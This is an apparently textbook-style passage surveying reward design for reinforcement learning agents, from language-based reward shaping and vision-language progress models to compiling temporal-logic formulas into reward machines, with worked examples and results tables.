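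A model trained on a lot of text may also take account of things the expert never mentioned. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, note that people who pick up a video game already expect keys to open doors and ladders to be for climbing. Their method, ELLM, gives a language model a description of the agent's situation, asks it for goals and rewards the agent for achieving them. In Crafter, a two-dimensional version of *Minecraft*, 64.9% of the suggested goals were sensible and achievable, but 13.6% didn't fit the situation, 16.4% went against common sense, and about 5% were impossible in the game, such as building a house.

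### Language reward shaping step by step

Language reward shaping means giving an agent extra reward when a learned model judges that its behaviour matches an instruction. The 2019 system, LEARN, does this in four steps:

1. **Encode the instruction.** A neural network turns the sentence into a vector, which is a list of numbers.
2. **Encode recent behaviour.** The program works out what fraction of the agent's steps so far went to each of the game's 18 actions.
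3. **Score the match.** Another network takes both lists and outputs the probability p_R that they are related and the probability p_U that they are not. The score is φ = p_R − p_U, which lies between −1 and 1.
4. **Pay the reward.** At each step the agent receives γφ_t − φ_{t−1}, times a weight, on top of any reward from the game.

The agent therefore gets the most reward by raising its score. With γ at 0.99, raising the score from 0.2 to 0.5 gives a reward of 0.295, and staying at 0.5 for another step gives a reward of −0.005.

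To train the networks, Goyal and colleagues cut 20 recordings of people playing *Montezuma's Revenge* into 2,708 three-second clips. They paid online workers to write the instructions they would give a friend to play that way. After filtering, 6,870 descriptions remained, including "ladder dwon and running this away". They made mismatched examples by pairing a clip's actions with another clip's sentence, or a sentence with random action frequencies. Preparing this data takes a lot of work, but the same model can then score many different instructions, including ones for rooms that weren't in its training data.

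The LEARN experiments used 15 tasks. In each, the agent had to get from a fixed start to a fixed goal, and the game gave a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. After 500,000 training steps, agents without language had completed their task 903 times on average, and agents with language 1,529 times. The paper reports this as a 60% improvement, but the figures give 69%. Learning was significantly faster with language on 11 tasks, slower on one and not clearly different on three.

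For "climb down the ladder", the language reward had a slight positive correlation with pressing "down" (0.07) and a strong negative one with the other common actions (−0.55 to −0.61), so it worked mainly by discouraging irrelevant actions. The reward did worse with "jump", probably because the game has separate actions for jumping, jumping left and jumping right, and people use one word for all three. One description of the task on which language slowed learning was "Jump once then down".

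In the terms of the previous section, LEARN checks only a soft version of an action constraint. "Down, down, right" and "right, down, down" have the same action frequencies, so LEARN can't detect order. It can't use "avoid the skulls" either, since the screen isn't one of its inputs. Goyal and colleagues suspect that actions were enough for their tasks because most objects in the game allow only one kind of interaction. Cao, Ramachandra and Yu (2023) extended LEARN in *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* and reported more completions than the original on 15 tasks from the game.

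### Cosine similarity and trained classifiers

LEARN's second network is a classifier, trained to answer whether a sentence and some behaviour belong together. The main alternative is to turn both into vectors in the same space and measure the angle between them. For vectors u and v, the cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity between the instruction's vector and the behaviour's vector is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. If the instruction's vector were (3, 4), behaviour at (6, 8) would score 1, behaviour at (4, 3) would score 0.96, and behaviour at (4, −3) would score 0.

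An early system of this kind, described in Kaplan, Sauer and Sosa's *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017), also played *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent followed a list of commands. A command counted as done when the dot product of the screen's vector and the command's vector was positive, and the agent then got a reward and the next command. It scored 500 points after 10 million frames, compared with 0 for DQN. The model checked only one command at a time, and the order came from the human-written list.

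In ELLM, a captioning program describes what the agent has just done, and a pretrained language encoder turns the caption and each suggested goal into vectors. The agent's reward is the highest cosine similarity between the caption and any goal, if that similarity exceeds a threshold. ELLM ignores goals that the agent has already achieved in the same episode, so that the agent can't collect the same reward repeatedly.

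The main advantage of cosine similarity with pretrained encoders is that it needs little or no data from the agent's own environment. A classifier needs labelled pairs, but its designers can choose mismatches that teach it the distinctions they care about. In *PixL2R*, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2020) trained a classifier-like model for a robot arm at a table. They paired videos with descriptions of *other* objects on the same table, so the network couldn't succeed by checking only that the named object was visible. Sukai Huang and colleagues made difficult mismatches by replacing the verb or noun phrases in real descriptions. They trained a classifier partly because the pretrained image-and-text models they tried were poor at encoding cartoon images.

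Both methods produce a graded score, so a partially matched trajectory can earn some reward. Later experiments showed that this partial reward can badly mislead an agent.

### How much behaviour the model takes in

The original PixL2R takes a sequence of frames from three cameras. Sukai Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, describe it as using only the current video frame, which is true of the version they tested. During training, the original also gets incomplete videos, and the correct score moves further from zero as more of the video is included. A quarter of the way through, for example, the correct score is 0.25 if the video matches its description and −0.25 if it doesn't.

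The 2020 experiments compared several versions on 16 scenarios in which a simulated arm had to do things like press a button or open a window. All of them added the language reward to a hand-designed reward:

| Reward | Mean successful episodes |
|---|---|
| Hand-designed reward alone | 79.4 |
| With language, full sequence from three cameras | 126.9 |
| With language, last frame only | 133.5 |
| With language, one camera | 100.4 |
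| With language, frame order ignored | 78.4 |
| With language, word order ignored | 138.3 |

The last frame was enough here because it shows how far the arm has got. It wouldn't be enough for "go down the ladder", because the screen soon looks the same whether Joe climbed or jumped. Averaging the frames without their order removed the whole benefit, because an unordered set of images doesn't show which way the arm is moving. Ignoring word order did no harm with short descriptions like "open the window", but a model that ignores it can't distinguish "the ladder after the belt" from "the belt after the ladder".

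ELLM bases its reward on a single transition, which is two successive observations and the action between them. This suits its version of Crafter, where one action can be a complete act such as eating a plant. But going down a ladder takes many actions, so for their own tests Sukai Huang, Liu and colleagues built a variant of ELLM that compares instructions written in advance with changes along the agent's trajectory.

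ELLM also needs its captioning program, which in most of the experiments got its information directly from the simulator. Such a captioner is a labelling function that outputs English. Although Du and colleagues also tested a learned captioner, ELLM reduces the need for detectors less than it first appears to.

### Potential-based shaping

Adding rewards can change an agent's behavior in unintended ways. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) describes a 1998 experiment in which an agent was learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. The designers added a reward for progress, and the agent rode in loops to collect it repeatedly.

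Ng, Harada and Russell found a remedy in 1999. The designer assigns each state a number Φ, its potential, and pays the agent only for changes in potential. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended this to potentials that depend on actions too. The "look-back" form of the reward compares the present step with the previous one:

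F_t = Φ_t − γ⁻¹Φ_{t−1}

where Φ_t is short for Φ(s_t, a_t). Suppose the agent is choosing an action at step t. The discounted total of all the shaping rewards from then on is

F_t + γF_{t+1} + γ²F_{t+2} + …
= (Φ_t − γ⁻¹Φ_{t−1}) + (γΦ_{t+1} − Φ_t) + (γ²Φ_{t+2} − γΦ_{t+1}) + …
= −γ⁻¹Φ_{t−1}

The intermediate potentials cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. After n further steps, the only terms left are γⁿΦ_{t+n}, which approaches zero over an endless run if the potentials are bounded, and a term that depends only on the previous step. Since that step has already happened, its term is the same for every action the agent could now choose, so shaping does not change which action is best.

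Sukai Huang and colleagues apply this form to language rewards, with a potential proportional to the number of the subgoal the agent has reached. Here is a short run with γ at 0.9 and a potential of 1 for the ladder and 2 for the belt:

| Step | Event | Φ | F | Discounted total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Joe starts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Down the ladder | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Waits | 1 | −0.111 | 0.81 |
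| 3 | Right on the belt | 2 | 0.889 | 1.458 |
| 4 | Attempt ends | 0 | −2.222 | 0 |

Joe gets encouragement along the way, but by the end he has gained nothing. If he goes in circles, moving from a potential of 1 to 2 and back, he gets 0.889 and then −1.222, a net loss of 0.333.

With the more common "look-ahead" form, γΦ_{t+1} − Φ_t, the sum leaves −Φ_t. If the potential depends on actions, this term varies with the action the agent is choosing now. As Behboudian and colleagues explain, the agent must then add Φ back when it compares actions. This isn't necessary if the potential depends only on the state.

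If jumping off the cliff gets Joe to the door sooner than taking the ladder, discounting makes the jump the better choice. Potential-based shaping is guaranteed not to change that, however clearly the expert asked for the ladder. This is fine if the expert mentioned the ladder only as a hint about how to reach the door. But if the expert wants Joe to use the ladder, the reward has to change the best policy.

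### Where practical rewards lose the guarantee

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that the cancellation requires the potential to be zero in every terminal state. Otherwise the agent keeps the last term. Suppose γ is 0.9 and Joe dies at step 4 with a potential of 2 that isn't reset to zero. He keeps 2 × 0.9⁴, or about 1.31. If he completes all five instructions and gets a game reward of 1 at step 20, his total is (5 + 1) × 0.9²⁰, or about 0.73, so an early death scores higher. With the reset, dying is worth 0 and finishing is worth about 0.12. LEARN's reward formula doesn't include a reset. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) deals with the same problem for potentials that depend on an agent's history.

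Many systems don't base the reward on changes in potential. ELLM uses the similarity score itself as the reward. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that the rewards it examines, which were written by a language model, lack the discount correction, so the guarantee doesn't apply. A bonus at every step can favour longer runs. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.1 per step for standing on the ladder can total up to 10 after discounting, ten times a reward of 1 for the door. Even a bonus that the agent can collect only once can change which trajectory is best.

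The guarantee also assumes that the shaping reward is added to the task's own reward. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes this from replacing the task reward with a learned one. With a replacement, nothing ensures that the learned reward favours the same policy as the original.

The original theorem also assumes a fixed potential, though later work extended it to potentials that change over time. Behboudian and colleagues examined a 2015 method that learns the potential from an expert's advice during training. Good advice still sped up learning, but the method could settle on a worse policy. Its designers thought that starting the potential at zero would keep the best policy unchanged, but the leftover term is the current potential of the action under consideration, which is no longer zero once learning has begun.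 Behboudian and colleagues' alternative lets the advice bias the agent's choices directly and gradually reduces the bias to zero.

### Rewards from comparisons

People can also teach a reward without describing the behaviour in words. A person watches two trajectories and picks the better one, and a network learns to give the preferred trajectory a higher total. A standard model of the choice is

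P(person prefers τ₁ to τ₂) = e^{R(τ₁)} / (e^{R(τ₁)} + e^{R(τ₂)})

where R(τ) is the sum of the learned rewards along τ. If the ladder run has a total of 2 and the cliff run a total of 1, the model predicts that the person will choose the ladder run 73% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards until the predictions fit the person's actual choices. Only the difference between the totals affects the prediction, so comparisons can't show whether either run is good enough.

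The data are pairs of trajectories, each pair labeled with the preferred one. This suits preferences that are easy to recognize but hard to put into words, such as whether a movement looks careful. But the pairs have to contain the relevant contrast. If nobody compares a run that uses the ladder with one that doesn't, the network has no direct evidence that the ladder matters. Each label also compares whole trajectories, so it doesn't identify the step that made the difference. When the agent starts behaving in new ways, developers may need to collect new comparisons and retrain the model. Other researchers use comparisons to infer a formula instead.

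### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

For robots, recent work has concentrated on estimating progress. A vision-language model is given a video and a task description, and it estimates how much of the task is complete. *RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) explains that many developers train such models on successful demonstrations and use each frame's position in the video as the correct answer, so frame 30 of 100 counts as 30% complete. This requires no human labelling, but it equates progress with elapsed time, and successful demonstrations contain few examples of a robot getting stuck or undoing its own work.

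Developers have tried several ways around this. ReWiND (2025) adds rewound videos so the model also learns from examples in which progress goes down. Robometer (2026) trains on comparisons between trajectories as well as on progress. Other methods add failed attempts or human labels.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained two models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, to score whole attempts. On their benchmark of real robot recordings with human-checked labels, the 8-billion-parameter model was the most accurate of 22 models, ahead of much larger general-purpose ones. They found that more accurate rewards led to better policies in simulation and on real robots.

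*TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) uses an existing model with no task-specific training. It measures the probability the model assigns to the task being complete, and reports that this tracks progress well on a benchmark of 130 real-world tasks. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that reasons about the video and estimates progress at every timestep, and these estimates are the only reward. The paper also gives a prompt for doing this with Google's general-purpose Gemini models. The prompt supplies the previous and current images and the last estimate, and asks for a conservative percentage if the model is unsure.

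Zhang and colleagues compared these rewards, along with a progress estimator called Large Reward Models, by training simulated robots from scratch on 75 tasks:

| Reward | Average success |
|---|---|
| Only for finishing the task | 8.8% |
| For each finished subtask | 11.8% |
| SOLE-R1 | 11.8% |
| RoboReward | 8.1% |
| Large Reward Models | 6.5% |
| TOPReward | 4.5% |
| Robometer | 4.4% |
| RoboStep, vision-language model checks steps | 49.0% |
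| RoboStep, programmed rules check steps | 58.8% |
| The benchmarks' own rewards | 67.0% |

Four of the five progress models did worse than a reward given only for finishing the task. This is hard to reconcile with the gains their developers report, though training from scratch is a demanding test because an untrained robot's movements look nothing like a demonstration. Zhang and colleagues still think progress models are useful for other purposes, such as selecting training data.

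RoboStep uses a large language model, GPT-5.5, to divide the task into steps and write a reward function for each one. A smaller vision-language model uses images to determine whether the current step is complete, and the next step's reward becomes active only when it is. This makes RoboStep similar to the automata that other researchers build from formulas. Unlike the video-based rewards in the table, the reward within each step uses information from the simulator, such as the positions of objects. This gives RoboStep an advantage, so its 49% is weak evidence for learning rewards from pixels.

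The comparison between RoboStep's two versions is more informative, because one uses programmed rules to decide whether a step is complete and the other uses a vision-language model. The rules did better overall, but the model did better on tasks with deformable objects such as cloth (31.5% against 27.0%) and fluids (51.9% against 39.5%), where it is hard to write a rule for when a cloth is folded or a liquid has been poured.

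## The case for compiling a formula into a reward

RoboStep relies on a language model to split a task into steps and write a reward for each one. If the expert writes a formula instead, an ordinary program can derive the steps and rewards from it, and anyone who reads the formula can check what the agent is rewarded for. Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019) argue for this approach in *LTL and Beyond*. They point out that a programmer always has to write the reward, so there is little reason to hide how it works from the agent. They want people to write tasks in whatever formal language suits them, and a compiler to convert every task into a common format, the reward machine.

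Compilation has three stages:

1. The expert writes one or more pairs of a number and a formula. The pair (1 : φ) means "pay 1 at every step where the history so far satisfies φ".
2. A program translates each formula into an automaton, which has a finite number of states and a rule for moving between them as it reads labels. Some states are accepting, and the automaton is in one of these exactly when the history so far satisfies the formula.
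3. The program attaches payments to the moves that lead into accepting states. The automaton is now a reward machine.

Camacho and colleagues prove that the machine gives the same reward as the original pairs for every history. The method works for LTL on finite sequences, regular expressions and several other languages, so a learning algorithm written for reward machines works with all of them.

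### The key, the door and the pit

The instruction "get the key, then reach the door, and never fall" is

◇(key ∧ ◇door) ∧ □¬fall

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, use a task of the same shape, in which an agent brings coffee to an office without stepping on the decorations. Joe's machine needs four states. Each cell below gives the next state and the payment:

| Current state | No event | key | door | fall |
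|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀: no key yet | u₀, 0 | u₁, 0 | u₀, 0 | failed, 0 |
| u₁: has the key | u₁, 0 | u₁, 0 | **done, 1** | failed, 0 |
| done | run over | run over | run over | run over |
| failed | run over | run over | run over | run over |

The run has to stop at "done" because the pair (1 : φ) gives a reward of 1 at *every* step where the history satisfies the formula. Otherwise, Joe could stand in the doorway for ten steps and collect ten rewards. Camacho and colleagues prevent this in their coffee task by adding a clause to the formula. Once the agent has the coffee, the clause lets it be in the office only at the last position.

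In this example, Joe is in a very small room with six positions. Five lie in a row (door, start, ladder, belt, key), and the sixth is a pit below the belt. Joe can go left or right, and pressing "down" while on the belt drops him into the pit. Unlike in the real game, the picture doesn't show whether he has taken the key.

If the state includes only Joe's position, the reward isn't Markov, because the reward at the door depends on whether he has the key. A policy that fixes one action for each position can't finish the task either, because Joe has to go right at the ladder on the way out and left on the way back.

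The solution is to make the state a pair: Joe's position and the machine's state. Six positions and four machine states give 24 pairs, but only 10 can occur. Joe can't be at the key in u₀, for example, because arriving there moves the machine to u₁. Two of the 10 end the run (the door in "done" and the pit in "failed"). The table shows the best action in the other eight, and the discounted reward Joe can still expect with γ at 0.9:

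| Position | Without the key (u₀) | With the key (u₁) |
|---|---|---|
| Door | right, 0.48 | run over |
| Start | right, 0.53 | left, 1 |
| Ladder | right, 0.59 | left, 0.90 |
| Belt | right, 0.66 | left, 0.81 |
| Key | cannot occur | left, 0.73 |

The agent is rewarded only for going left from the start in u₁. The reward and the next pair both depend only on the current pair and the action, so the reward is Markov again and any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can learn the task. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that a policy receives the same expected discounted reward in the paired problem as in the original one.

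Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening counted 700,000 screen states, so a four-state machine would allow up to 2.8 million pairs of screen and machine states. The program doesn't have to list them, since it can update the machine's state after each label and pass it to the agent along with the screen.

The machines can get large. If the expert writes several formulas, the sizes of their automata multiply, so three automata with four states each can produce a machine with 64 states. A single formula can also require an automaton whose size is double exponential in the formula's length, and 2 to the power 2ⁿ passes 4 billion at n = 5. Camacho and colleagues note that this is the worst case and that existing translation tools work well in practice.

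### What an agent can do with the machine's structure

An agent that knows the machine can learn more from each step. Suppose Joe walks from the start to the door before he has the key. With ordinary learning, he records only that this move earned nothing. With the machine, he can also look up that the same move would earn 1 in u₁. After each step, Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore give the agent one experience for every machine state, most of them hypothetical. By the time Joe first picks up the key, he knows the last part of the way to the door. This method still converges to the best policy, given a table of values and unlimited exploration.

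A second method trains a separate policy for each move between machine states, such as one for getting the coffee and another for reaching the office. It learns quickly but can settle on a worse overall plan, a behaviour other researchers call myopic. For example, the coffee policy goes to the nearest coffee station, even if using another would make the whole trip to the office shorter.

The program can also derive potential-based shaping from the machine without help from the expert. Camacho and colleagues treat the machine as a tiny game in which the agent chooses the next label. With γ at 0.9, u₁ is worth 1 in this game and u₀ is worth 0.9, and the potential is minus that value. The resulting extra rewards look strange. Falling from u₀ earns 0.9, and each further step in u₀ earns 0.09. They are harmless because they add up to the same amount on every run:

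- Falling at once earns 0.9.
- Wandering around without the key forever also earns 0.9.
- Fetching the key and leaving in seven steps earns 0.9 plus the discounted payment for the door, 0.53, or 1.43 in total.

Camacho and colleagues tested these ideas in two grid worlds and in a "water world" where the agent has to touch moving balls, with 30 runs of each method. Agents that used the machine's structure learned much faster than ordinary Q-learning in all three. Shaping improved learning further in the grid worlds but not in the water world, the only test with neural networks. Camacho and colleagues found this surprising and did not explain it. One likely reason is that the machine changes state only when an event occurs, so the shaping reward is the same whether or not the agent is getting closer to the next ball.

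### Progression: rewriting the formula as the agent acts

Instead of building an automaton in advance, a program can rewrite the formula after every step so that it states only what remains to be done. This is called progression. The rules are short:

- A proposition becomes *true* if it is in the current label and *false* otherwise.
- ○φ becomes φ.
- φ U ψ becomes ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ (φ U ψ)), where φ′ and ψ′ are what φ and ψ themselves become.
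- "And" and "not" apply to the rewritten parts.

It follows that ◇φ becomes φ′ ∨ ◇φ and □φ becomes φ′ ∧ □φ. After simplification, Joe's formula changes like this:

| Event | What remains |
|---|---|
| None yet | ◇(key ∧ ◇door) ∧ □¬fall |
| Joe takes the key | ◇door ∧ □¬fall |
| Joe goes through the door | □¬fall |
| Joe falls, at any point | *false* |

The formula never becomes *true*, because "never fall" is still in force after Joe has gone through the door. A program that pays when the formula becomes *true* would never pay him. The expert can avoid this by limiting the ban to the task itself:

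¬fall U (key ∧ (¬fall U door))

The formula becomes ¬fall U door when Joe takes the key, then *true* when he goes through the door. The original formula, these two and *false* correspond to the machine's four states.

In *Instruction Following in Text-Based Games*, Tuli, Li and colleagues used progression to make an agent follow written instructions. They tested this on cooking games in TextWorld, where the agent reads a description of its surroundings and chooses among text commands. The game tells the agent to read a cookbook, which contains the recipe that earns points. GATA, then the leading agent of its type, mostly ignored this instruction and opened the cookbook in at most 3 of 20 test games. When Tuli and colleagues removed the instructions and retrained the agent, its scores hardly changed. On slightly harder recipes, it completed the whole task only about half as often as one would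 expect from its points.

Their own agent, LTL-GATA, receives the instructions as formulas. A simple program extracts them from the game's text, which has a regular format. There are three kinds:

- ◇player-at-kitchen, in games where the agent has to find the kitchen
- ○cookbook-is-examined
- ◇p₁ ∧ ◇p₂ ∧ …, with one proposition for each thing the recipe requires

If the instruction is to get a carrot and an apple at some point, only the apple remains once the agent picks up the carrot. The agent reads the remaining formula as text at every step. It earns 1 when a formula becomes true. When a formula becomes false, it loses 1 and the game ends. The labels that mark what is true at each step come from GATA's memory, a graph of facts such as where each object is.

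LTL-GATA outperformed GATA, so GATA's trouble came at least partly from how it received the instructions. But the setting is favourable, because the sentences follow templates, which makes them easy to translate, and the memory supplies accurate labels. The recipe formula also doesn't specify order, and it leaves out intermediate steps such as fetching a knife, which the agent still has to learn from experience.

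### Tasks that never end

Progression doesn't help with an order to patrol. The formula □◇start, "keep returning to the starting point", turns back into itself after every label, so it never becomes *true* or *false*. Researchers use a Büchi automaton for such tasks. It accepts an infinite sequence of labels if its run on that sequence visits an accepting state infinitely often.

The obvious reward is 1 for each visit to an accepting state, but ordinary discounting makes this go wrong. Suppose Joe has two patrol routes:

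- The long route always works and brings him back to the start every 100 steps.
- The short route brings him back every 10 steps, but half the time a trap catches him at the outset and he never returns.

The long route satisfies the formula with probability 1 and the short one with probability 0.5, but with γ at 0.99 the long route has a value of 0.58 and the short one 4.73. The short route still has the higher value when γ is raised to 0.9999 (about 500 against 99), because it yields rewards ten times as often.

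The early translations differ in how they handle acceptance. In 2014, Sadigh and colleagues used Rabin automata, which specify some states that the run must keep visiting and others that it must eventually stop visiting, so their method had to reward visits to the first kind and penalize visits to the second. In 2019, Hahn and colleagues and Hasanbeig and colleagues used limit-deterministic Büchi automata, in which only visits to accepting states count. In the method of Hahn and colleagues, each of these visits gives the run a small chance of ending in success, so a run that keeps returning to accepting states forever will eventually succeed, however long it takes between visits.

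A later method, eventual discounting, achieves much the same by applying the discount only at each visit, not at the steps in between. With γ at 0.99, the long route is now worth 100 and the short one 50, which is the right order. A run that fails after many visits can still mislead the agent. If a third route brings Joe back 200 times and then always traps him, it never satisfies the formula but is worth 86.6, more than the short route. A higher γ does help here. At 0.9999, the third route is worth 198 and the short one 5,000.

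Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, give a bound for this error that follows from a 2023 theorem by Voloshin and colleagues. The policy that maximizes the reward falls short of the best possible probability of success by at most

2 log(1/γ) × O

where O is the largest number of accepting visits that any policy makes, on average, in runs that fail. With γ at 0.99 and O at 5, the shortfall is at most 0.10. With O at 50, the bound is just over 1 and says nothing. A suitable γ therefore depends on the environment, which the agent doesn't know when it starts learning.

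### A limit on what agents can learn

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that no choice of reward or algorithm removes this difficulty. They require a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. For any ε and δ, the agent must, with probability at least 1 − δ, learn a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because the agent doesn't know them. The guarantee must hold in every environment.

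They prove that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if, for some fixed number H, the first H positions of any sequence determine whether it satisfies the formula. "The key now and at the next step" qualifies, with H = 2. ◇door and □¬fall don't, because for any H, Joe could first reach the door or fall after position H. Nearly every formula so far in these sections is not learnable in this sense.

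The intuition comes from two environments. In each, the agent starts in a waiting room with two buttons. One opens the exit with a tiny probability p at each press, and the other opens a trapdoor with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens. The environments differ only in which button does which. The task is ◇exit.

An agent that keeps pressing the right button will get out eventually, so its probability of success is 1. With the wrong button, it is 0. But until something opens, the agent has no evidence about which environment it is in and can only guess. After N presses, it has seen something happen with probability

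1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

For any N, a small enough p makes this as close to zero as we like. With a million presses and p at one in a billion, it is about 0.1%. For a failure rate δ below one half, Yang and colleagues derive the requirement

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

With δ at 0.1, the agent needs at least 16 samples if p is 0.1, 1,609 if p is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be even smaller, no fixed number of samples is enough for every environment. The proof then shows that every formula without a fixed H has such a pair of environments.

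Yang and colleagues also ran several existing algorithms on the two-button problem, including ones from Sadigh's and Hahn's groups, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. As p fell, the algorithms needed far more samples to learn a nearly optimal policy with 90% reliability.

The theorem concerns guarantees that hold in every environment, so it doesn't imply that learning will fail in any particular game. An agent can learn ◇door in a room where the relevant events happen often, but it can't know from its samples alone that it is in such a room.

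### Ways around the theorem

The most direct solution is a deadline. "Reach the door within 1,200 steps without falling" has a fixed H, so the theorem guarantees that an agent can learn it. Deadlines are clumsy to write in plain LTL, where a condition that holds for 100 steps needs 100 terms joined by "and". Some researchers have designed more compact languages. *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani, 2020) describes one with a compiler that also shapes the reward automatically.

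If the designer knows something about the environment, such as its smallest transition probability, a guarantee is possible for plain LTL too. In the two-button problem, that knowledge would limit how long the agent has to wait for evidence. Another option is an algorithm that reports the best ε it could achieve within a given budget, though the guarantee is empty if that ε is 1.

The more general reply is to change the objective. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) proves that a bound on the number of samples exists whenever the objective is uniformly continuous, meaning that for any ε there is an H such that events after the first H positions can change the value by at most ε. The paper also shows that a bound exists whenever a program can compute the value to any desired accuracy. These conditions are sufficient but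 not necessary, and the bound no longer has to be polynomial.

Joe's reward machine meets the condition. It gives a reward of 1 at most once, so anything after the first H steps can change the discounted total by at most γᴴ. With γ at 0.99, this bound falls below 0.01 after 459 steps. Satisfaction of ◇door is not continuous in this sense, because two runs can be identical for a million steps and still have values of 1 and 0 if the agent then goes through the door in one and never does in the other. The 2023 paper applies its result to discounted reward machines, to the geometric LTL of Littman and colleagues, and to a method with several discount factors.

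This answers the theorem, but the guarantee applies to the discounted reward rather than to the formula. Suppose Joe can reach the door safely in 200 steps, or in 50 steps with a 30% chance of a fatal fall. With γ at 0.99, the safe route is worth 0.13 and the dangerous one 0.42. Joe will reliably learn to take the dangerous route from the compiled reward, although the expert told him never to fall and didn't mention speed. The machine handles the run's history, but the discount factor reintroduces the preference for speed that a formula avoids.

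Using average reward per step as the substitute removes the discount factor but doesn't solve the two-button problem. If an agent earns 1 for every step after it gets out, its long-run average is 1 with the right button and 0 with the wrong one, but the agent still can't tell the buttons apart. Learning algorithms for average reward also have no guarantees without extra assumptions about the environment, as Yang and colleagues note in the 2021 paper.

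### One policy for many formulas

Most of the methods so far train an agent on one formula or a fixed set. DeepLTL trains a single policy that can then follow formulas it has never seen. It works as follows:

1. During training, the agent receives random lists of things to reach and things to avoid on the way. It earns 1 for completing a list and loses 1 for touching something it should avoid. The lists get longer as it improves.
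2. When someone supplies a formula, a program builds its Büchi automaton and finds every path that leads to an accepting state and can return there forever.
3. The program converts each path into a list. For Joe, this is "reach the key and avoid falling, then reach the door and avoid falling".
4. The agent estimates how well it would do on each list from its current position and follows the most promising one.

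Because the estimate covers the whole list, the agent isn't limited to the nearest subgoal. If it may go to either a green or a yellow zone but must never enter a blue one, it can pick the zone that is safer to reach. Jackermeier and Abate discount every step, accepting a slightly lower chance of success in exchange for speed.

Experiments compared DeepLTL with two earlier methods on 16 complex formulas in three settings: a grid of letters, a simulated robot that moves between coloured zones, and a flat world with overlapping regions. Each method trained for 15 million steps. DeepLTL succeeded in 96% of runs on average, compared with 80% for GCRL-LTL, which combines separately learned skills, and 61% for LTL2Action, which uses progression. DeepLTL's lowest success rate on any formula was 86%, while each of the other methods fell to 7% or less on at least one. DeepLTL also usually needed fewer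 steps to finish a task, although another method was faster on three of the flat-world tasks. On one task in the robot setting, it took about 300 steps, while the others took more than 400. On patrol tasks, it completed more cycles than GCRL-LTL on all six formulas.

### Taking safety back out of the reward

Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, argue that a single reward is a poor way to teach an agent about danger. Their method, ACQL, extracts from each automaton state the subgoals that would advance the task and the conditions that must hold to avoid permanent failure. In u₀, Joe's subgoal is the key and his safety condition is not falling.

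The agent learns about subgoals and safety separately. For subgoals, it uses hindsight experience replay. If it aimed for one place and reached another, it also treats the attempt as a successful trip to the place it reached, so it can learn before it has ever completed the task. For safety, a second network predicts the agent's lowest safety margin at any later time. A negative value means that the agent will break the safety condition at least once. The agent then chooses the action with the highest expected reward among those predicted to be safe.

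The hardest tests used a simulated four-legged robot with eight joints. The table shows the percentage of runs that met the specification after 5 million training steps:

| Task | ACQL | Logical Options Framework | Reward machine with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1, then goal 2 | 98.8 | 91.2 | 1.2 |
| Both goals in any order | 98.8 | 76.2 | 2.5 |
| One goal, never enter the zone | 85.0 | 8.8 | 3.8 |
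| Stay out of the zone until goal 1, then goal 2 | 87.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep visiting both goals, never enter the zone | 77.5 | 0 | 0 |

For the last task, a run counted as a success if the robot completed at least one loop and never entered the forbidden zone. The Logical Options Framework trains a separate policy for each subgoal and subtracts 1,000 from the reward for every unsafe step. It did well except when a task included a forbidden zone. The reward machine, which gives the robot no credit for getting closer to a goal, did badly even without one. This fits the lack of benefit from shaping in the water world.

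Manganaris and colleagues also removed each part of ACQL in turn across all their simulated robots. Without hindsight replay, average success on the tasks other than the loop fell from 91.5% to 12.9%. When the second network predicted the sum of future violations instead of the worst moment, success on the safety tasks fell from 75.4% to 4.6%. They then trained a policy for a robot arm in a model of a storage cabinet that had three places to reach and two obstacles. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated runs, and they also used it on a real arm in a real cabinet.

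These results support writing the task as a formula but are evidence against compiling all of it into one number. ACQL gets its advantage on the safety tasks by treating "never" separately from "eventually" during learning. It can't handle every formula, because it requires a deterministic Büchi automaton, and none exists for "eventually stay at the door for good". It also considers only the current subgoals, which makes it short-sighted in a way that DeepLTL is not.

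### Learning the memory instead of building it

The newest approach keeps the formula as a test but doesn't give the agent an automaton. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (Brozovich, Zhang and Ying, 2026) trains two networks. The predictor reads the whole run so far and estimates the probability that the agent will satisfy the specification. The actor chooses actions based on the current state and the predictor's internal features. To predict well, the predictor has to track what an automaton would, such as whether Joe has the key.

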